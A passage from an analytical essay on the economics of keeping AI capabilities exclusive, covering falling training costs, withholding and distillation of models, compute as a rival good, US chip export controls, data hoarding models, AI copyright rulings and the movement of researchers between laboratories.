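More recent evidence also points to rapid gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan attributes this to better methods. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations.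 At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million.

The sixfold rate may be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's record of how badly its pretrained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. If better methods are the cause, training costs may now be falling faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. But more computing or more suitable training data would also reduce the error, and Radar Digital notes that measures of overall capability have not sped up to match.

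### Followers reach old capabilities while leaders reach new ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs need not end a leading developer's advantage. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability, but it also lets each developer get more from the computing power it already has, so those with the most can reach new capabilities.

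Both effects follow from the equation that Ho and colleagues used. When b rises, a follower needs less computing for the same capability, while a leader that keeps its computing constant gains about 0.3 points a year. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing and both know the same methods. The difference between them is k log 10, or about 0.39 points, whatever the value of b, because better methods raise both by the same amount. With its computing fixed, the follower needs about 15 months to reach the leader's current capability, and by then the leader will have advanced too.

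The leaders are also buying more computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the computing used for training also grew fourfold each year, it would add about 0.23 points a year to the 0.3 from better methods. This is a rough guide, because much of the money pays for serving customers. But a follower on a fixed budget would fall further behind in capability every year, even if it kept matching older models.

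This reply reassures a developer that wants to stay ahead, but not a government that wants to keep a particular capability, such as help with making a weapon, out of other hands, because that capability gets cheaper whatever the leader does next. Many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large collections of chips. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) warns in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need as little computing as Kaplan's figures suggest, smaller collections that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answers that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have needed more.

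The reply is also weaker in commerce than in research. If last year's capability is good enough for most customers, a follower can sell it cheaply and take much of the revenue the leader needs to fund its next model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long exclusion lasts in practice. Bengio and colleagues estimated that it was less than a year in early 2026. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, are still some months behind.

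The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. A nine-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 0.26 points at the earlier pace and 0.52 at the later one, which is half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Any such estimate probably understates the lag for some purposes. If imitators aim at well-known benchmarks, as the White House suggested, their models will look closer to the frontier than they are on other work. Researchers also usually compare open-weight models with closed models that are on sale, which leaves out developers' unreleased models.

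### Withholding the model altogether

A developer that sells no access to its model gives competitors no outputs to imitate. This is the strictest form of exclusion, and it costs the developer sales.

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. The stated purpose was to prevent misuse, but the restriction also kept competitors from signing up as ordinary customers and distilling the model, which means training their own models on its answers. The selected organisations could still save those answers, so Anthropic had to trust them.

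The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on June 9. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A developer can use the same method to withhold the capabilities it most wants to protect while selling access to the rest.

Withholding one model does not stop competitors from learning from the developer's other models. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba took place almost entirely while Mythos Preview was restricted, so it presumably targeted the Claude models still on sale. Anthropic nevertheless told the senators that distillation was helping China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. If that is right, a developer that wants to protect its best model fully would also have to stop selling the models just below it, which for most developers means giving up most of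 their revenue.

Withholding a model also does not prevent others from developing an equal one independently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a less certain gain in finding them. If the trend continued, other leading developers could expect to match Mythos in exploiting flaws by about the end of 2026, even if Anthropic had never sold any of its answers.

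## Compute is rival and easier to withhold

Anyone who steals, imitates or downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and chips can't be copied like files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute close to a private good. Compute is rival because an hour that a chip spends on one party's work is unavailable to everyone else.

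Whoever holds a chip can also shut other people out. A person can use a chip only by possessing it or renting it from someone who does. The holder controls the network that carries instructions to the chip and can also simply unplug it. A hacker may break in and run her own jobs, but the holder can look for unexplained use of electricity and computing, and can easily expel her after finding her.

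Published data and algorithms are much harder to withhold than compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They rate the excludability of compute as high, of data and trained models as medium, and of algorithms as low.

However, an owner who expels an intruder gets the chips back but not the computing time already used. Someone who has spent three months training a model on those chips can leave with the weights, as can a tenant whose lease is cancelled, and the weights are a file that anyone can copy. To stop a rival from training a model, the owner has to cut off access before the training is finished.

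### How many copies can a thief run?

Let C be the number of chips a party can use, and c the number that one running copy of a model occupies. The party can then run

N = C / c

copies at once. Take the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can just hold the terabyte of weights, and c is 8. An owner with 800,000 such chips can run 100,000 copies. A thief with a tenth as many chips can run a tenth as many copies, or 10,000. At an assumed rent of $6 an hour for each chip, those 10,000 copies cost him about $4.2 billion a year, even if the theft itself cost almost nothing.

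Weights and chips are complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable, but weights depend more on chips than chips do on any particular weights. Stolen weights are useless without chips, but a rival that has chips can run an open-weight model or train a new one instead of stealing weights. A government that wants to hold a rival back can therefore achieve more by withholding chips than by guarding one particular model.

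Withholding chips makes weights partly excludable again, since a rival may have the file and still get little use from it. How little depends on the task, because each of the thief's copies is as capable as each of the owner's. Suppose that the government that stood to gain $1.5 billion from a stolen model needed 10,000 copies for that, but has chips for only 1,000. If B₀ is the yearly benefit of N₀ copies, the benefit of N copies might be

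B = B₀ (N / N₀)ᵃ,

where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the extra copies matter. If every copy is equally useful, a is 1, and the theft is worth $150 million. But the government would presumably use its first copies for its most valuable tasks. With a at 0.5, a tenth of the copies provides 32% of the benefit, and the theft is worth about $470 million. If the government wants only a few hard problems solved, a is near 0, and the shortage of chips hardly protects the owner at all.

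### When a rented model runs short

A developer that rents out a model faces the same limit. If it runs 100,000 copies and each can answer 50 people at once, it can serve 5 million people at once. If 6 million send requests at the same time, a million have to wait, unless the developer raises its price, moves some customers to a smaller model or turns them away. Its own researchers need the same chips, and in an emergency the developer may give them priority over a foreign government that rents the model.

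The developer may itself rent its compute. SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX cannot train Grok on those chips while Anthropic is using them. Three months' rent is $3.75 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A competitor that owns the data centre could do a good deal of harm by declining to renew the lease.

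Chip shortages pushed up rental prices in the autumn of 2026. On September 7, the four-year-old H100 cost $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, attributes the rise to companies turning to old chips because they could not get newer ones. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from October 1. Prices peaked in October and November and then fell, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese news item. The table gives hourly rents from Ornn, a platform for trading compute, with peaks calculated from the reported falls.

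| Chip | September 7 | Autumn peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 |
| B300 | not given | about $14.30 | $10.87 |

Even after the fall, an H200 cost 43% more than in early September and a B200 34% more. The level of prices is less certain than their direction. In mid-October, one index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

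The shortage may be easing for some uses but not others. In late November SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* also reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that only deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters cost more (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk has an interest in high prices because he has chips to rent out, but his claim is plausible. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while separate copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings.

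### Where the supply chain narrows

High rents would normally attract new suppliers, but very few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. The estimates below date from about 2025 and come from *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay by the American think tank IAPS.

| Stage | Main supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, United States | 80–95% |
| Making the most advanced logic chips | TSMC, Taiwan | about 90% |
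| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. The extreme ultraviolet kind, which prints the finest circuits, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues note that a chipmaker might manage without these machines, but much less efficiently.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Without enough memory, a chip cannot hold its share of a large model, however fast its processor is.

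Electricity also limits the use of compute, but a foreign rival usually cannot withhold it as it can withhold chips. With its cooling and networking, an H200 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the owner with 800,000 of them needs about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. A country short of power can be left with chips it cannot switch on. The demand for power also makes large data centres hard to hide. Only about 140 sites in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues.

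Each stage depends on the others, so a government with power over one of them can hold up the whole chain. The United States has power over several. It can forbid Nvidia to sell, and its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to certain chips that other countries make with American technology. But it needs Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate, and cooperation reduces sales for companies in both countries.

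The finished chips are concentrated too. According to IAPS, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If China stole an American model and both countries ran it on all their chips, China could run about a fifth as many copies as the United States.

### What the United States withholds from China

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 and similar chips to China. Applications to export them there had previously faced a presumption of denial. Under a rule that followed on January 15, 2026, officials would review each application individually, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The chips would first have to enter the United States for testing and would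 be subject to a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

The export conditions printed in the Federal Register treat chips as rival goods. Exports must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number that go to customers in the United States. These conditions would be pointless for a file, since giving someone a copy doesn't reduce the supply for anyone else.

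Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reports company revenue of $115.84 billion for that quarter, so the licensed sales made up about 2%.

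Chinese companies could also get compute by renting it in other countries. A Shanghai company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre uses the chips without importing any. American officials closed part of this route on May 31, when they clarified that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's operations anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had. The guidance also did not settle what happens when a Chinese company rents chips that somebody else owns.

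The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, covers rented computing. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company.

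"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations in a large training run, but they could run 95 copies of the trillion-weight model. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked to work as one. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit in each of ten unconnected centres still could not train a frontier model, but it could perhaps run nearly a thousand copies of one.

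The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social networks. That exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also run language models. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule removes model weights from the export control list. Little changes in practice, because the government had never enforced that listing, but American export policy now relies on controlling chips to restrict what a rival can do with weights.

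China objected the day after the rule came out, and two days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

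The rule may benefit American developers regardless of its effect on China. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that the curbs could, in the short term, make more chips available to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. So a government can have commercial as well as military reasons for shutting out a rival's companies.

### Would China build its own chips instead?

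Critics argue that controls push China to develop the industry the United States wants it to lack. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, whom IAPS quotes, wrote that "scarcity fosters innovation". He expected China to end up with advanced chips of its own as well as the efficient methods it learned under the controls.

IAPS answers that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell their own chips. This shows that compute is valuable, but Villasenor can accept that. His argument is about a country's industry over many years, and governments do sometimes keep out useful foreign goods while their own manufacturers learn to make them.

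A better reply is that building the industry takes a long time. Suppose China would make competitive chips in 15 years if it could buy American ones freely, and in 10 if it could not. The controls would deprive China of good chips for 10 years, and the United States would lose 5 years of sales and influence afterwards. That is worthwhile if the next few years of AI are decisive, but not if the contest lasts decades. People disagree about export controls largely because they disagree about which of these to expect, and chip counts can't settle that.

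IAPS compares compute to oil and cites the 1941 American embargo against Japan as an example of control over a strategic resource. Japan attacked the United States that December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The example shows that a state can withhold a rival good, but also that the excluded state may turn to force. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, chips can be used for years. The H100 came out in 2022, and the price of renting one was rising in September 2026. A chip embargo slows the excluded state's growth without shutting down the chips it already has, so it makes that state less desperate in the short term than an oil embargo would.

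### Leaks, laptops and the uses that need many chips

Chinese AI companies also gain access to restricted chips despite the controls. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, while the Commerce Department left a gap in its rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but says it complies with the law.

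The billions may include chips that suppliers delivered lawfully, so they are not an estimate of smuggling. Smugglers hide their sales, which makes smuggled chips hard to count, and lawyers disagree about what the rules allowed. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Any count would therefore depend on whose reading of the rules one accepted.

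Whether such leaks defeat the controls depends on how many chips a use needs. The table assumes that H200s cost $6 an hour and that training runs at the same speed as before.

| Use | Chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model of 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each | none beyond a good laptop | none |
| Running one copy of a trillion-weight model | 8 | $420,000 a year |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in four months | about 24,000 | $417 million in total |
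| Running 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model | 80,000 | $4.2 billion a year |

Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, enough for the training run in the table. That sum is less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. So a fairly small leak could let an excluded country train one model of that size, if it got the chips into one place and connected them well. Export controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent this, and preventing it gets harder every year as the cost of training falls.

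A leak of the same size helps a country much less if it wants to use AI widely. With 25,000 chips it could run about 3,100 copies of the trillion-weight model, compared with the owner's 100,000 in the earlier example. Frontier developers also need far more compute than their final training runs use, because they try many methods that fail. The controls can therefore let many chips through and still keep a country well behind in the amount of AI it can use.

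Small models are a more serious problem for controlling AI through chips. A model of 30 billion weights compressed to half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop, and export rules cannot keep laptops out of a country. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised models needing little compute could be dangerous, and that regulators cannot find every copy of a model whose weights are public. They recommend leaving small amounts of compute unregulated. This protects privacy and ordinary business, but it leaves chip controls offering little protection against a criminal who needs one small model to help with one attack.

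Compute still limits uses that need many copies or very large training runs. A country with an excellent model but few chips may be unable to offer it to most of its population. Its army could use the model to plan an operation but not to examine every image from its satellites. The limit also applies to research by AI agents, which developers now run in large teams. IAPS expects that as agents improve, developers will be able to turn compute into many kinds of mental work. If so, a developer with ten times as many chips as a thief could assign ten times as many agents to designing the next model, even though both have the same weights today. It is less clear how much faster the developer would progress, since agents working in parallel may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

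## Data can be shared and people cannot be in two places

A developer with plenty of chips still needs training data and people who know how to train a model. Data can be copied, like a model's weights, so any number of developers can train on the same collection, whereas a researcher can work for only one of them at a time. But owners often keep data scarce on purpose, and a researcher who changes employers brings her knowledge to the new laboratory while the old one retains it.

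### Why owners hoard data

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that because data is non-rival, society gains when many firms use it. The driving records from one company's cars could also improve every other company's self-driving software. But a company that sells its records to competitors makes it more likely that one of them will replace it. Being replaced would hurt its shareholders badly but the economy much less, since another company would still make the cars. So the company sells less data than would be best for society.

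In their model, each sale of a product creates one unit of data. The data a firm can use is

D = αxY + (1 − α)B,

where Y is the firm's output, and so also the data its own customers create, x is the share of that data it uses, B is the bundle of data available from other firms, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. With L workers, the firm produces

Y = D^η × L,

where η measures how much data matters. Every firm's equation contains the whole of B. If data were rival, like steel, the firms would have to divide B among themselves.

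The cost of selling comes from a third equation. If a firm sells a share s of its data, its yearly chance of being replaced is

δ = ½δ₀s².

In their 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti set δ₀ at 0.4. At that value, a company worth $2 billion that sells 13% of its data has an expected loss of about $7 million a year from the risk of replacement. If it sells 49%, the expected loss is $96 million a year. Selling nearly four times as much data increases the risk fourteenfold, so buyers would have to pay a great deal to persuade the company to sell that much.

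The working paper compares four arrangements. Welfare here means consumption, adjusted for lost privacy and for growth, as a share of the best possible outcome.

| Who decides | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Yearly chance of replacement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers, who own the data | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms, which own the data | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
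| A government that bans data sales | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

Jones and Tonetti warn against treating these numbers as a measurement of the American economy. The last row in particular depends heavily on how the model makes the benefits of sharing grow with the number of firms. The ranking of the two kinds of ownership is more robust. Consumer ownership usually does better across a wide range of assumptions, and where firm ownership does better, the difference is less than 1%.

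### Who gains from each kind of ownership

When firms own the data, established companies gain. They use all of it themselves, ignoring their customers' wish for privacy, and new competitors have to start with almost no data. Established companies sell little of their data because they worry about competitors, and this incidentally gives customers a little privacy.

When consumers own the data, they can sell the same records to several companies. In Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data*, a Tesla driver sells her driving records to Tesla and also to Waymo. She pays more for the car because the deal no longer gives Tesla exclusive use of her data, but the fees from other buyers could make up for it. Tesla loses some of its protection from competitors because they can get the data too.

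This result depends on consumers being unable to promise to sell their data to only one company. If they could, Tesla would offer to pay each driver for exclusive rights, most would accept, and the data would be as closed as before. A law against exclusive contracts would prevent this. Without one, giving people ownership of their data might affect who gets paid for it more than who can use it.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. When a competitor also gets a company's data, the company can still do everything with the data that it could do before. The data is worth less to the company because it has lost an advantage, and the fear of that loss drives the hoarding in the model.

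A government competing with another state has a stronger reason to hoard data than Tesla has. Unlike the planner in the model, it cares very much which country's firms survive.

Hoarding data holds a competitor back less when the benefits of more data diminish quickly. Jones and Tonetti looked at image-recognition systems trained on 10 million to 300 million pictures and found that errors were proportional to M^−β, where M is the number of pictures and β averaged 0.082. A competitor with a tenth of the pictures would therefore make about 21% more errors, which is a handicap but not a crippling one. A competitor that lacks a whole kind of data, such as records of people repairing large computer systems, could be much worse off than the formula suggests, because more data of the kinds it already has would not help.

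### Four kinds of training data

The data that frontier developers use comes from several places, and owners protect it in different ways.

| Data | Main barrier | How the barrier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as web pages | Copyright law and blocks on automated downloading | Courts may allow the use, and downloaders can disguise themselves |
| Licensed archives, such as a newspaper's back issues | Contract and passwords | A buyer leaks the archive, or pirate copies already exist |
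| User interactions, such as conversations with a chatbot | Secrecy, since only the company that runs the service sees them all | Hackers, staff, or users who pass on their own conversations |
| Specially built training tasks | Secrecy and contracts with the people who write them | Staff or suppliers take them elsewhere |

Public text is the closest of these to a public good. Many website owners ask automated programs to stay away, but the request works only if the programs' operators choose to obey it. Requiring a login works better, but it also keeps out readers and search engines.

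An archive's owner can sell the same material to more than one buyer. Reddit, for example, licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. An archive is therefore a club good, meaning it is excludable but not rivalrous, and a developer that wants exclusive access has to pay the owner enough to turn other buyers away.

AI companies get data from user interactions at no extra cost as they run their business. People often describe a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improves the model further. In Jones and Tonetti's economic model, this loop is weak. With η at 0.06, a firm with 10% more workers produces 10.7% more. The effect might be larger for AI agents, since a record of an agent failing at a real job and a person correcting it shows exactly what the next model has to learn.

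A specially built task gives a model something to do and a way to check the result. For example, an engineer might take a working program, introduce a bug that is hard to find, and add tests that pass only if the model fixes it. Such tasks are used in reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the difference between models. They are expensive because skilled people have to write them, and they are not available on the web.

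The tasks are also small. A hundred thousand of them, at 10 kilobytes each, take up one gigabyte and could be sent over the 100-megabit connection in the earlier example in 80 seconds. Five trillion words of text, at about six bytes a word, take up 30 terabytes and would take four weeks to send. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect the bulk of a developer's data, much of which a competitor could collect for itself, but hardly protect the part most worth stealing.

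### What American courts have decided

Copyright law determines how much material a developer may use without asking. In the United States, most of the argument is about fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. As of early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

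Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025. Each decision was narrow, addressing a distinct use on the evidence in that case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted the training as fair use but not the company's storage of pirated books in a central library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

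Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic had won on training and was paying for how it got the books, so it is misleading for Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, to call the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The settlement covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. Buying used copies of the same books and scanning them, at perhaps $20 a book, would cost about $10 million.

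The *Bartz* ruling and the settlement make it expensive to use pirated books, but developers can still train on books they buy. An author can make a developer pay for a copy, as a bookshop does, but cannot refuse to let it train on that copy or charge extra for the training. A payment also does not remove what a model has already learned, and $1.5 billion is not much of a deterrent to a frontier developer. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

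The next important ruling went against a developer. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for legal questions to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS trained the search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos specially for the training, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors.

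On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. This was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court's reasons included ROSS's plan to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The ruling protects the work of selecting and summarising court opinions, but the opinions remain free for anyone to use.

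This looks much like the hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's model. According to the trial judge's opinion, ROSS first asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. Thomson Reuters meanwhile used its headnotes to train its own AI search tool. The appeals court's reasoning helps an owner most when whoever copies its data wants to displace it, which is also when the owner is least willing to sell. There is a reasonable case for protecting owners in this situation, since Thomson Reuters might not pay editors to write headnotes if any competitor could use them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, data is a by-product that firms would create anyway, so the model mostly leaves out this drawback of sharing.

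How far the ruling extends is uncertain. Mills reads it as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. On that reading, an owner could make its data more excludable by offering to sell it. Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* points out that the trial court recognised a market for licensing works as training material, which helps other plaintiffs. But the appeals court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system did not generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. One candidate is the New York litigation against OpenAI, in which the company has publicised 20 filings that support fair use (Esfandiari 2026, *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for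 AI Training*).

Canadian news publishers tried a different argument when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of getting around technical protections. Because this claim concerns how a developer got access to the data, it might succeed even if a court considered the training itself fair. If it did, a paywall would protect publishers better than a copyright notice.

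All of this restrains developers that American courts can reach, but a Chinese company that trains at home on the same books may never face an American judge. A strict ruling could therefore raise costs for American developers while doing little to keep the data from their foreign competitors, the reverse of what export controls on chips are meant to do. OpenAI made this argument to the White House in March 2025. The argument suits its interests, but OpenAI is right that copyright law is a poor way to deny data to another country.

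### A hire moves labour and copies knowledge

Jones and Tonetti point out that every hospital can train its software on the best collection of scans, but the world's most talented radiologist can't work in every hospital at once. AI researchers' working time is also rival, just as a chip's is.

Only part of what a researcher knows is rival. Romer counted skill as rival, and good judgement about which experiments to run is a skill that may take years to acquire. But a researcher also knows particular findings, such as that a promising method stops working in large models, and these are non-rival. She can explain such a finding in a minute, and it could save the listener a failed experiment costing millions of dollars.

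Suppose one laboratory has 200 leading researchers, and a competitor with 100 hires ten of them. The first laboratory's advantage in labour falls from 2:1 to about 1.7:1 (190 to 110). The competitor also learns any findings the ten bring with them, but the first laboratory still has those findings. If all ten worked on the same project, any one of them could pass on most of its findings, so the other nine are valuable mainly for their labour. An employer therefore risks exposing more secrets when it loses one person from each of ten projects than when it loses ten people from one project.

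The history of the industry fits this account. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose model briefly took first place in a popular ranking in March 2024. By November of that year, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. OpenAI still knew how to make GPT-4, but that knowledge no longer set it apart. Departing staff were one cause, along with published research and cheaper training.

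Knowledge in people's heads is also harder to guard than data. A company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it, as Jones and Tonetti point out, but it cannot check what a departing employee remembers.

### Paying people to move, and to stay put

Employers mostly compete for researchers with money. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that offers of that size went to only a few senior people. That summer the *New York Times* reported that Meta had raised its offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, to about $250 million over four years.

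An offer like that comes to $62.5 million a year. A developer that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, as Anthropic does, would recover that amount if the researcher made its spending just 0.16% more productive. Such high pay may mean that chips have become so expensive that small improvements in how a company uses them are worth a great deal of money, so it does not show that talent is scarcer than chips. The company may also be paying partly to keep the researcher from working for somebody else.

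An employer might prefer a contract that stops people from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, does not enforce such non-compete clauses against ordinary employees. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them across the United States in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule before it took effect and the agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so other states still apply their own rules. China lets employers bind senior staff and people who know secrets for up to two years, if the employer pays them compensation. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers on its payroll for up to a year, provided they do not work for a competitor.

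A year's wait makes a researcher's findings less valuable, because competitors may discover the same things in the meantime. It also wastes a year of her labour. Samuelson's objection to the toll on an uncrowded road is stronger here, because the employer pays to keep her labour, a rivalrous good, idle.

Trade-secret law covers some of what non-compete clauses do not, but it works best against people who take files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres into his personal cloud account. Prosecutors said he did this for about a year, starting in 2022, while building ties with Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

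Prosecutors could show the jury the files Ding had copied, though the copying went on for months before Google discovered it. If he had instead memorised a few important design choices and described them to his new colleagues, Google might never have found out. If it had, a court would have had to decide which of those ideas were secrets and which were part of an engineer's ordinary skill.

States can also try to keep researchers at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. Other reports that spring said some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. These are press reports of unpublished instructions, so it is hard to know how many people they affect.

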